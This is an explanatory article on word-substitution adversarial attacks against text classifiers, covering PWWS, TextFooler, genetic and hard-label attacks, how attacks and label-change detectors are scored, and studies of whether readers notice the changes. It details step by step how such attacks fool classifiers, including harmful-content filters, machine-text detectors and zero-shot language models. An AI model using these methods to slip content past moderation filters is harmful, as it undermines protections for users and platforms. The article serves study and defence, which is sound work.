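# Word-substitution attacks that people are not meant to notice, and their detection by changes in the predicted label

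## Text classifiers, predicted labels and adversarial texts

A word-substitution attack replaces a few words of a text so that a text classifier puts it in the wrong class, while a human reader should still find the same meaning and notice nothing odd. A text classifier is software that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, praise or complaint, sports news or business news. Spammers had a motive to mislead such software long before neural networks became the standard way to build it. In its survey, NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, traces adversarial examples against the simple classifiers in spam filters back to 2004.

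Attacks on neural text classifiers have multiplied since 2018, and defences have followed. *CHECKHARD* (Nguyen-Son, Ung et al., 2022) and *VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano et al., 2023) are detectors that replace the words of an incoming text one at a time and check whether the predicted label changes.

### Confidence scores and hard labels

A classifier learns its task from examples that people have labelled. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) describes a network that attack researchers still use as a target. The network turns each word into a list of 300 numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways. Filters, which are small pattern detectors, then slide along the sentence and cover three, four or five neighbouring words at a time. The network keeps only the strongest response of each filter. With 100 filters for each window size,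 every sentence becomes 300 numbers, whatever its length. The last layer computes a raw score z for each class. The softmax rule then gives class k a probability of e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j, so the probabilities add up to 1.

The probability a classifier gives a class is its confidence score for that class, which some researchers also call a soft label. The hard label is the class with the highest score. For example, a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative might give one review 0.95 for positive and 0.05 for negative. If someone replaces a word and the positive score falls to 0.55, the hard label is still "positive", so only a person who can see the scores can tell that the label came close to changing. If a second replacement lowers the positive score to 0.45, the hard label changes to "negative".

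In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) show a review that begins "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", which their classifier labelled positive with 99.9% confidence. An attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the label became negative, with 56.3% confidence. With more than two classes, the predicted label can have an even lower score. Among four news topics, 30% is enough if the other three scores are each smaller.

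### Two conditions for an adversarial text

The definition that both label-change detectors use comes from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced the attack TextFooler. An adversarial text must satisfy

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

Here X is the original text and X_adv is the altered one. F is the target model, the classifier that the attacker wants to fool, and F(X) is the hard label it gives to X. Sim measures the similarity of two texts on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε (epsilon) is the lowest similarity that the attacker accepts. The attacker must therefore change the label while preserving the meaning of the text.

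Both halves of the formula are less strict than they look. The first compares two outputs of the same model without reference to the correct label, so a changed label is wrong only if the model was right about the original text and the meaning has survived. Researchers usually ensure that the model was right by attacking only texts it labels correctly. The second half depends on the check used for Sim. TextFooler converts both texts into lists of numbers with a sentence encoder and compares the lists. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), another common attack, has a much weaker check in the CheckHARD experiments: it may not change stop words such as "the". Jin and colleagues also wanted human readers to give the altered text the same label as the original, to find the same meaning in it, and to find it natural and grammatical, but the formula has no term for grammar or naturalness.

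Nguyen-Son and colleagues illustrate the definition with a line from a film review, "A warm, funny, engaging film", which a convolutional network labels positive. PWWS replaces "funny" with "amusing" and then with "laughable", but the label stays positive. It keeps "laughable" and tries "engage" and "pursue" in place of "engaging", and the label still doesn't change. When it tries "charter" instead, the network labels "A warm, laughable, charter film" negative. Only this last version is adversarial, because every earlier one fails the first condition.

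The example also shows how much depends on the second condition. Two of the five words have changed. "Charter" is a near-synonym of "engage" only in the sense of hiring something, and "laughable" is not usually praise.

The CheckHARD paper calls adversarial text "unrecognizable by humans", meaning that people can read it but do not recognise it as altered. The idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker can change a photograph's colours by amounts too small to see. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that text has no real counterpart to this, since anyone who compares two different sentences can tell them apart. They substitute "non-suspicion", which requires the altered text to look unmodified to someone who has not seen the original.

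Morris and colleagues distinguish non-suspicion from meaning, grammar and overlap in spelling. They change the opening of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to "Am I gonna". This preserves the meaning and grammar, but a reader may well suspect tampering because "gonna" does not belong in a sonnet. Suspicion also depends on context, since wording that passes in a small child's homework would stand out in an academic paper. Some attackers do not need to avoid suspicion, because people who download an illegally shared document may know that somebody has altered it and not mind. Whether readers overlook substituted words has to be tested empirically, because a similarity score does not measure it.

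### What the attacker or the detector can see

An attacker's method depends on how much of the target model the attacker can see. In what NIST calls a white-box setting, the attacker can read the model's parameters and calculate how a small change to any part of the input would change the model's scores. Researchers study this setting mostly to learn how well a system withstands the strongest possible attacker.

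More often the attacker can only send texts to the model and read the replies, one query at a time. If the replies include confidence scores, the attack is score-based. In TextFooler, a score-based attack, the attacker does not know the model's architecture, parameters or training data, but gets the prediction and its score after every query. The attacker can then use the fall from 0.95 to 0.55 to identify the replaced word as one worth changing.

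Attackers have the least access in the hard-label setting, which *PivotAttack* (2026) defines as one where they obtain the predicted label but neither gradients nor scores. NIST calls attacks in this setting decision-based, while most research on text calls them hard-label. Such an attacker would receive the label "positive" whether the score was 0.95 or 0.55, and so must search without knowing whether a substitution has brought the label closer to changing. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) runs several hard-label attacks in sequence, because one attack often succeeds on texts where another fails.

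"Hard label" can describe what the attacker sees or what a defender uses. CheckHARD is a hard-label detector because it needs only hard labels from the target model. But PWWS, the attack in most of its experiments, picks its substitutes by the change in confidence score. The attacker's access and the defender's are independent, so a detector that works from labels alone may face an attacker who sees scores. In *Label Forensics* (2025), the phrase describes the access of an investigator, neither attacker nor defender, who examines a classifier whose workings are hidden. A detector that needs only labels is useful to a defender because it can work with a classifier that outputs nothing else.

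### Target models and test texts

Four target models recur in the experiments:

- The CNN (convolutional neural network) is the design that Kim described, which responds to short runs of neighbouring words.
- The LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the words in order and updates a running memory at each one.
- BERT relates every word of a text to all the others, and its developers trained it on a large body of unlabelled text before anyone adapted it to a particular task.
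- RoBERTa has essentially the same architecture as BERT, with longer training on more text.

This is also roughly their order of ability, from weakest to strongest. In the CheckHARD experiments, the CNN classified 81.9% of unaltered film-review sentences correctly, the LSTM 83.5%, BERT 93.3% and RoBERTa 95.3%. The VoteTRANS experiments add DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. All of these models are small and old by the standards of 2026, but Chen and colleagues still attack a CNN, an LSTM and DistilBERT, and add the large language model Qwen2.5.

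The test texts come from five public collections. The table's first length column gives the averages in the CheckHARD and VoteTRANS papers, and the second gives the averages reported for the same collections by Kim, by Jin and colleagues, and by Chen and colleagues.

| Test set | Texts | Classes | Average words | Other published averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | Positive, negative | 8.7 | 8 and 19 |
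| Rotten Tomatoes | Sentences from film reviews | Positive, negative | 18.65 | 18 and 20 |
| AG News | Titles and summaries of news articles | World, sports, business, science and technology | 38.78 | 43 |
| Yelp | Customer reviews | Positive, negative | 135.21 | 133 and 152 |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews | Positive, negative | 235.72 | 215 |

Most of the differences are small and could come from different ways of splitting a text into words, but the difference for SST-2 is large. Kim counts 9,613 sentences with an average of 19 words, and notes that the collection also supplies the phrases within those sentences as separate training items. Chen and colleagues list 70,000 training items with an average length of 8. The figure of 8.7 is therefore very probably an average over phrases as well as sentences. The standard test portion consists of 1,821 whole sentences, so the SST-2 texts that attackers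 altered probably averaged about twice 8.7 words. One changed word is about a twentieth of a 19-word sentence, compared with less than half a per cent of an average IMDB review.

### How researchers score attacks and detectors

In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 110 of 125 test texts correctly, an accuracy of 88%. An attack on those 110 finds adversarial versions of 100. The classifier is now right on only 10 of the 125 texts, so its accuracy under attack is 8%. The attack success rate is 100 out of 110, or 91%. PWWS caused a similar drop in a real test, reducing the CNN's accuracy on SST-2 from 81.9% to 4.5%.

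The 100 adversarial texts now go to a detector, mixed with 100 original ones.

| | Flagged as adversarial | Passed as original |
|---|---|---|
| 100 adversarial texts | 80 | 20 |
| 100 original texts | 10 | 90 |

The following measures use the standard formulas in Google's teaching material on classification. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of original texts that it flags by mistake, 10 out of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are adversarial, 80 out of 90, or 88.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.889 × 0.80 / (0.889 + 0.80), or 84.2%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers when they are far apart, so a detector that flags only a few certain cases and misses the rest cannot have a high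 F1.

When a test contains equal numbers of adversarial and original texts, F1 equals twice the true positive rate divided by one plus the sum of the true and false positive rates. Mozes and colleagues report a true positive rate of 76.4% and a false positive rate of 9.3% for their detector against PWWS on IMDB reviews. The formula gives 82.3%, which matches the F1 they published.

Precision and F1 depend on the ratio of original to adversarial texts, which experiments set equal for convenience. If the invented detector were run on 1,000 original texts and the same 100 adversarial ones, its two rates would not change, but it would raise 100 false alarms alongside its 80 correct ones. Precision would drop to 44%, and F1 to 57%. Results also depend on how the detector is set. Most detectors calculate some quantity and flag a text when that quantity passes a threshold, and a laxer threshold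 catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Mozes and colleagues chose their threshold so that the detector flagged at most 10% of the original texts in a separate tuning set.

"Original" in these counts means that no attacker has altered the text, whether or not the classifier labels it correctly. The CNN mislabels about 18% of unaltered SST-2 sentences, and a detector that flags one of these is usually scored as raising a false alarm. This affects label-change detectors in particular because, as Nguyen-Son and colleagues observed, texts that a model misclassifies without an attack share the characteristics of texts that an attacker has altered.

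## How attacks choose and replace words

To change a text's predicted label by substituting words, an attacker has to decide which words matter most, what could replace them, which replacements would damage the text too much, and how to search the possible combinations. Published attacks differ mainly in how they make these four decisions.

### The components of an attack

Most words in a text have little influence on its label, so an attack usually begins by ranking them by influence. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) gives the example of an attacker who picks out "wonderful" in a review and tries "wondrous" instead. Substitutes can come from a dictionary of synonyms, from embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words, like those in Kim's network) or from a language model. Constraints then remove unsuitable candidates, such as a noun in place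 of a verb. The search procedure determines the order in which the attack tries the remaining candidates and when it stops. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that most recent work still follows this pattern of ranking and then searching.

The search method matters because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of words. If each of ten words has five substitutes, there are six options per word, counting the original, and 6^10 versions of the text, or about 60 million. A greedy search tests only a small fraction of them because it settles one word at a time and never revisits a choice. With 50 substitutes in total, it can finish in fewer than a hundred queries, but it may miss two substitutions that work only as a pair.

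TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks, divides each attack slightly differently, into a goal function that checks for success, a transformation that lists the substitutes, a set of constraints, and a search method that includes the word ranking. Its version of PWWS counts any wrong label as success, takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, never changes a stop word or the same word twice, and searches greedily in order of word importance.

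Researchers can change one component of an attack and keep the rest. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022) compares a new search method with that of PWWS, using the same WordNet synonyms for both, so any difference in success came from the search. Label-change detectors can likewise use an attack's substitution rules without its search.

### PWWS step by step

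Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, introduced PWWS. The attack starts by measuring the saliency of each word, which is the fall in the true class's probability when the word becomes unknown to the model:

S(x, w_i) = P(y_true | x) − P(y_true | x̂_i)

Here x is the original text, w_i is its i-th word, y_true is the correct class, and x̂_i is x with w_i replaced by an unknown-word marker.

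PWWS then tries every WordNet synonym of w_i in the original text and keeps the one that lowers the true class's probability most. The size of that fall is ΔP*_i. The score that determines the word's place in the order is

H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP*_i

where softmax, the same rule that gives a classifier its probabilities, turns the saliencies into weights. The attack sorts the words by H, from highest to lowest, and replaces them one after another until the label changes.

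In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives the four-word review "Clever, touching little film" a positive score of 0.92.

| Word | Score when unknown | Saliency | Weight | Best synonym | Score with synonym | Fall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clever | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.275 | cunning | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.088 |
| touching | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.304 | affecting | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.061 |
| little | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.208 | trivial | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.075 |
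| film | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.214 | picture | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.006 |

"Clever" has the highest product, so PWWS replaces it with "cunning". The positive score falls to 0.60, but the label stays positive. PWWS then replaces "little" with "trivial", giving "Cunning, touching trivial film". The positive score falls to 0.31, the label changes to negative, and the attack stops without changing "touching" or "film". If the four words have nine synonyms between them, the classifier has by then received 15 different texts: the original, four with an unknown word, nine with a single synonym, and the final version.

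Neither saliency nor the fall alone would have produced this order. "Touching" has the highest saliency but its best synonym has only a moderate effect, while one synonym of "little" causes the largest fall even though "little" has almost no saliency. The fall usually affects the order more than saliency does, because saliency is a difference between two probabilities and cannot exceed 1. Softmax can therefore give a word with the maximum saliency only e (about 2.7) times the weight of a word with none. In the example, the weights range only from 0.208 to 0.304.

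The altered review reads oddly because WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and PWWS uses them regardless of context. "Trivial" is a synonym of "little" when "little" means unimportant, but the reviewer meant small.

WordNet has few useful synonyms for names and numbers, so Ren and colleagues added a rule for named entities, such as people, places and organisations. The rule lets PWWS replace an entity with the most frequent one of the same type in texts from the other classes. In one published example, the attack makes a CNN label a negative IMDB review positive by changing only the writer's rating, from "1/10" to "7". The named-entity rule presumably supplied the "7". A human reader could reasonably conclude that the writer's opinion had changed too.

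To test how much the order of replacement matters, Ren and colleagues ran simpler attacks with the same WordNet synonyms on a CNN that classified 86.6% of IMDB reviews correctly. Choosing synonyms at random reduced its accuracy to 45.4%, with 22.0% of the words changed. When the attack chose the most damaging synonym for each word but took the words in reading order, accuracy fell to 10.0%, with 15.1% of the words changed. Ordering the words by saliency alone gave almost the same result, with 9.6% accuracy and 14.4% of the words changed. PWWS reduced accuracy to 5.5% and changed only 3.8% of the words. Most of the drop in accuracy came from choosing good synonyms, and the order mainly reduced the number of words that had to change.

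### Substitutes from embeddings and language models

TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one in turn and measuring how far the true class's score falls. If the deletion changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new class's score. For example, if deleting a word lowers the positive score from 0.55 to 0.40 and so raises the negative score from 0.45 to 0.60, the word's importance is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30.

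For each important word, TextFooler collects up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, all with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word. It uses counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. In ordinary embeddings, words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", lie close together because they occur in similar contexts. The attack keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original, puts each into the sentence, and rejects those that make the sentence encoder's similarity score too low.

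If any remaining candidates change the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it uses the candidate that lowers the true class's score most and moves on to the next word. PWWS chooses all its synonyms by testing them in the original text before it replaces anything, whereas TextFooler tests each candidate in the text as already modified.

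In their prose, Jin and colleagues describe a similarity check that compares each candidate with the original sentence, but their pseudocode compares it with the current version, which may already contain several substitutions. Under the pseudocode, a series of small changes could each pass the check but together make the text very different from the original. Later researchers tightened these constraints after asking people to rate the results.

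BAE draws its substitutes from BERT's masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, note that BAE can insert words as well as replace them. BERT-Attack uses the same source of candidates, but ranks words by masking them, whereas TextFooler deletes them. Unlike WordNet, which ignores context, a masked language model offers words that fit the context even when they differ in meaning from the original. For example, "dull" is as natural as "funny" after "the film was". Attacks that use such a model therefore depend heavily on a separate check of meaning.

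### Genetic and particle-swarm search

A greedy attack edits a single version of the text, while a genetic algorithm keeps a population of versions, combines the better ones, makes random changes and repeats. The genetic algorithm can find substitutions that work only in combination, but it needs more queries.

In 2018 Alzantot and colleagues used this approach, taking substitutes from an embedding space and using a language model to remove words that didn't fit the context. Singh and colleagues developed a recent descendant, GAversary, which stores each version of the text as a list of positions and replacement words. It starts with 60 versions, each with up to five changes. Versions with a smaller gap between the true class's score and the wrong class's score are more likely to become parents. Two parents produce a new version, which has a 50% chance of inheriting each of their replacements.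 Mutation then picks a random word that isn't a stop word and finds candidates that fit the four words on either side. It keeps the candidate that moves the prediction furthest towards the wrong label. The process ends when a version fools the classifier or after 20 generations, because Singh and colleagues saw no improvement beyond that point.

GAversary has no constraint on part of speech or sentence similarity. To explain how it stores changes, Singh and colleagues turn "green grapes are very tasty" into "green apples are highly tasty". "Apples" fits the sentence but changes its meaning. In its best result, GAversary reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE reduced it to 27.6%. However, GAversary changed almost twice as many words as BAE, and its texts were slightly less similar to the originals. Part of its advantage may therefore come from looser constraints rather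 than the genetic search.

Particle-swarm attacks also work on many versions of a text at once. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) describes each version as a particle with a location in the space of possible texts. In particle-swarm optimisation generally, each particle moves towards the best location it has found and the best found by the whole swarm. The best-known attack of this type takes its substitutes from HowNet, a dictionary that labels words with sememes, or basic units of meaning.

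*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) lists results for both types of search against LSTMs on IMDB. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues succeeded on 97.0% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words. The particle-swarm attack succeeded on all of them and changed 3.7%. The two attacks also drew on different substitutes, so the figures do not show which search is better.

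### Attacks that use only labels

All the attacks above use the classifier's confidence scores to choose their next step. A hard-label attack uses only the predicted label. *TextDecepter* (2020), an early attack of this kind, notes that important words are hard to locate without the scores. The hard-label setting is still realistic, because the operator of a classifier can easily hide the scores.

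Maheshwary and colleagues solved this problem by searching in the opposite direction. Their attack first alters the text heavily enough to change the label, and then undoes as much of the damage as it can while the label stays wrong. It has three stages:

1. The attack picks 30% of the words at random and replaces them, one at a time, with random synonyms of the same part of speech, until the label changes. The synonyms come from the 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings.
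2. It tests what happens when each original word returns on its own, and sets aside any restoration that would bring back the correct label. It sorts the others by how similar they make the text to the original, and carries them out in that order until the next one would correct the label.
3. A genetic algorithm looks for better replacements at the positions that are still different. It prefers versions closer in meaning to the original, and discards any that the classifier labels correctly.

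The review from the PWWS example can illustrate the second stage if we ignore the 30% limit, which would allow only one change in four words. Suppose the stage starts with "Cunning, affecting trivial picture", which the classifier labels negative, and the similarity measure ranks "touching" first for restoration, then "film", then "clever". The label stays negative after the attack restores "touching" and then "film". Restoring "clever" makes the label positive, so the attack keeps "cunning" and ends the stage with "Cunning, touching trivial film". PWWS produced the same text using scores, but here the attacker has seen only labels.

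Maheshwary and colleagues measured the effect of each stage on IMDB reviews with BERT as the target model. After the random replacements, 20.1% of the words were different and the similarity score was 0.60. Restoring original words reduced the share to 6.0% and raised the similarity to 0.80. The genetic algorithm then reduced the share to 3.1% and raised the similarity to 0.89. Restoration achieved most of the reduction and required only repeated checks of the label. Some of the final texts differ from the originals by a single word. For example, the predicted label for "Highly watchable stuff" became negative when "exceedingly" replaced "highly".

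Later attacks were designed to achieve the same result with fewer queries or smaller changes. TextHoaxer also starts from a heavily altered text, but searches in the continuous space of word embeddings, where it can move by small amounts. *HQA-Attack* (2024) treats the task as an optimisation problem. Each word may be kept or replaced by a synonym, and the attacker looks for the version that fools the classifier while staying as close as possible in meaning to the original.

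Hard-label attacks before *TextHacker* (2022) checked the label only to see whether a version had succeeded. TextHacker also uses the labels from its past attempts to estimate how important each word is to the classifier, without access to scores. If the label tends to change when a certain word changes, that word is probably important. CheckHARD and VoteTRANS later used the same signal to detect attacks.

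*PivotAttack* also estimates importance from labels, but starts from the original text. It searches for a small set of "pivot" words that are enough to keep the label stable. To test a set, it keeps those words, hides others at random, and counts how often the label stays the same. A bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of trials among competing options, selects which sets get more queries. In the sentence "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" was not enough, but keeping "great" and "character" was. The attack then replaces the pivot words with near neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings.

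Query limits considerably affect how well attacks perform. Maheshwary and colleagues do not report how many queries their attack needs, but with a population of 30 and up to 100 rounds, combining parents alone can take about 2,900 queries per text. The PivotAttack experiments allowed every attack only 100. The table gives each attack's success rate against BERT under that limit, with the average share of words changed in brackets.

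| Attack | Search | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maheshwary and colleagues | Random start, restoration, genetic algorithm | 36.6% (5.3%) | 6.4% (2.0%) |
| TextHoaxer | Altered start, search in embedding space | 37.0% (4.9%) | 5.8% (3.4%) |
| TextHacker | Local search with learned word importance | 38.5% (6.2%) | 7.4% (2.5%) |
| PivotAttack | Original text, pivot words | 47.5% (5.9%) | 9.7% (1.0%) |

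The comparison did not include HQA-Attack. All four success rates are far lower on Yelp, where 100 queries amount to less than one per word of an average review. Maheshwary and colleagues set no such limit in their own tests and reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 7.4% on Rotten Tomatoes and from 96.5% to 5.2% on Yelp, which correspond to success rates of about 91% and 95%. The two groups trained their own copies of BERT, but a gap this wide must be largely due to the number of queries. A service could make these attacks much weaker by limiting how often a user can submit texts.

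Word ranking accounts for less of the difference. Replacing PivotAttack's pivot words with random ones lowered its success rate against an LSTM on Rotten Tomatoes only from 50.6% to 46%.

### Success on older classifiers

The original experiments found that classifiers of the time were very easy to fool.

| Attack | Target model | Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
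| PWWS | CNN | IMDB | 86.6% | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| PWWS | CNN | AG News | 90.6% | 56.7% | 16.8% |
| TextFooler | CNN | AG News | 91.5% | 1.5% | 15.2% |
| TextFooler | BERT | AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| TextFooler | BERT | IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | BERT | AG News | 94.2% | 5.8% | 12.2% |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | BERT | IMDB | 90.0% | 1.1% | 3.1% |

PWWS did much worse on the four topics of AG News than on the two classes of IMDB, and Ren and colleagues observed that classifiers with many classes were harder to attack. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because TextFooler reduced a similar CNN's accuracy to 1.5% on the same news collection. TextFooler probably did better because it can try up to 50 neighbours per word, while PWWS relies on WordNet, which has only a handful of synonyms for many words.

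BERT resisted TextFooler slightly better than the CNN did and required more queries to attack. On IMDB, TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries per review against BERT and 524 against the CNN. On Rotten Tomatoes sentences, it averaged 166 against BERT and 123 against the CNN.

A hard-label attack, which had access only to labels, did more damage than TextFooler, even though TextFooler had scores. The hard-label attack searches for much longer and can reconsider its earlier substitutions, while TextFooler goes through the words once and keeps every substitution it makes.

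Success rates from different papers are not always comparable. Maheshwary and colleagues report a 43.3% success rate for PWWS on AG News, which is 100% minus the classifier's 56.7% accuracy after the attack. The usual formula excludes texts that the classifier misclassified before the attack, and gives a rate of about 37%.

An adversarial text that fools one classifier often fails to fool another. Maheshwary and colleagues altered IMDB reviews to fool BERT, then tested them on two other classifiers. The CNN still labelled 85.0% of them correctly and the LSTM 86.9%, compared with 89.2% and 89.8% on unaltered reviews. Some other attacks transferred better, and reviews altered to fool the LSTM reduced the CNN's accuracy to 73.6%. An attack of this kind mostly exploits weaknesses of the particular model it queries, so a second classifier can help a defender.

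### Large language models and harmful-content filters

By 2025 researchers were running hard-label attacks on large language models that act as classifiers. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) uses GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as its main target models and includes HQA-Attack among the attacks it compares. The PivotAttack experiments cover smaller open models, Gemma 3 and the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The table shows PivotAttack's success rate with 100 queries per text. In the zero-shot setting the model classifies texts from an instruction alone, while in the fine-tuned setting it has been trained further on labelled examples of the task. Yahoo is a collection of questions and answers on ten topics.

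| Target model | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | Yelp | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50.6% | 37.8% | 16.8% | 42.3% |
| BERT | 47.5% | 30.6% | 9.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 32.1% | 29.6% | 3.9% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 44.1% | 52.6% | 16.1% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 62.2% | 54.6% | 39.8% | 88.7% |

Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 much harder to fool on every dataset. The fine-tuned model did better than BERT on Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp, almost the same on SST-2, and worse on Yahoo. A language model given only an instruction was often easier to fool than the older classifiers.

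The zero-shot results on Yahoo should be read with caution. All eight attacks succeeded on more than 82% of the texts, even attacks that did poorly elsewhere, and PivotAttack changed only about one word in a hundred. This is probably because the model's choice among ten overlapping topics was already unstable. The models are also small by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence of how often the same attacks would fool the largest ones.

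Filters for harmful content are a more practical target, because the people who write such content have a reason to evade them. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked a BERT classifier that separates rumours from other tweets about news events. TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler with tighter constraints, succeeded in 58.3% of attempts. An attack that used a large language model to rephrase parts of the tweets succeeded in 43.6%, so rephrasing passages is not always more effective than replacing words. The strongest attack, which combined changes at several levels of the text, succeeded in 75.0%.

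Chai and colleagues also cite a 2024 result on a related system, a RoBERTa detector of machine-written text. Synonym replacement reduced the detector's AUC from 99.6% to 51.1%. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen machine-written text above a randomly chosen human-written one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

Their own defence used a language model to write several paraphrases of each incoming tweet, and averaged the classifier's scores over them. Against this defence, TFAdjusted succeeded on 16.4% of its attempts, less than a third of its rate against the unprotected classifier.

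## Whether people notice the changed words

Jin and colleagues opened the TextFooler paper by describing adversarial examples as having "imperceptible alterations". The success rates in the previous section don't measure whether people notice the changes, because a text counts as adversarial once the label changes and the text passes the attack's own automatic checks. When researchers showed such texts to readers, the readers found more than half of them suspicious, although most of the texts still conveyed the right label.

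### Three separate claims

The statement that people do not recognise an attack combines three claims:

- Readers give the altered text the same label as the original.
- They find the same meaning in it.
- They do not suspect that anyone has altered it.

The altered review "A warm, laughable, charter film" does badly at keeping the original's sentiment, keeping its meaning and sounding natural. "Charter" expresses no opinion, so a reader can judge the sentiment only from "warm" and "laughable", and some would call the review negative, as the classifier did. The meaning has changed too, because the original called the film engaging and "charter film" has no clear meaning. The sentence is still easy to read, but hardly anyone describes a film this way, so a careful reader would probably wonder why "charter" is there.

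Other altered texts keep the original meaning or read naturally, but not both. In examples that Morris and colleagues collected from TextFooler, "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", which is still roughly praise but looks odd. In another review, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", which reads smoothly but removes the reviewer's complaint.

All of these texts remain legible. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes attacks that try to preserve a text's meaning from attacks that try to preserve its appearance, for example by changing a few characters. Another example from Morris and colleagues shows how a heavy character attack might turn Shakespeare's line into "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" People can work out what it says, but they can also see at once that someone has tampered with it. The three claims don't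 apply to strings that people cannot read, such as a run of random-looking characters, because these strings have no meaning to preserve and no label that a reader could assign.

### How often readers suspect alteration

Most researchers who devised attacks used only a few human judges. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) counted two for TextFooler, three each for BAE and BERT-Attack, and six for PWWS. They then ran a much larger test with 378 adults, recruiting 200 through a paid survey platform and the rest through university networks, LinkedIn and similar channels. Among the participants, 136 were native or bilingual English speakers, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited proficiency.

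The altered texts came from nine attacks on DistilBERT models that classify film and business reviews. The attacks were BAE, BERT-Attack, PWWS, TextFooler, CLARE (which takes its substitutes from a masked language model), a greedy attack by Kuleshov and colleagues, the genetic attacks FGA and IGA, and the particle-swarm attack PSO. No text was longer than 50 words.

The questionnaire had three parts. In the first, participants read five altered and five original texts in mixed order, one at a time. They labelled each one positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity of meaning, and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Those who chose "computer-altered" then marked the words they suspected. In the second part, participants saw four more altered texts, were told how many words had changed in each, and marked that many words as suspect. In the third, they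 compared the same four texts with the originals.

| Attack | Readers gave the right label | Readers suspected alteration | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.55% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
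| Kuleshov and colleagues | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Original texts | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

Readers suspected 60.33% of the altered texts, nearly three times the rate for the originals. Even for FGA, the attack that raised the least suspicion, the rate was 46.55%. PWWS, the attack used in most of the CheckHARD experiments, had the second-highest rate, so "unrecognizable by humans" is a poor description of the altered texts in those experiments.

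Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts that were more heavily altered than usual. They deliberately covered every level of alteration up to 40% of the words, and by their published counts, about 63% of the judgements in the first part of the study were of texts with more than 20% of the words changed. Participants were more suspicious when a larger share of the words had been changed, so this choice may have raised the overall rate of suspicion.

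An earlier test suggests that selecting heavily altered texts had only a small effect on the later study's results. Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers a mixture of original Rotten Tomatoes sentences and TextFooler's versions, without this selection. TextFooler changes about 19% of the words in such sentences. The workers labelled 570 of 1,000 altered texts and 186 of 1,000 originals as computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rates in the later study would give an accuracy of 69.5% on an equal mixture of altered and original texts.

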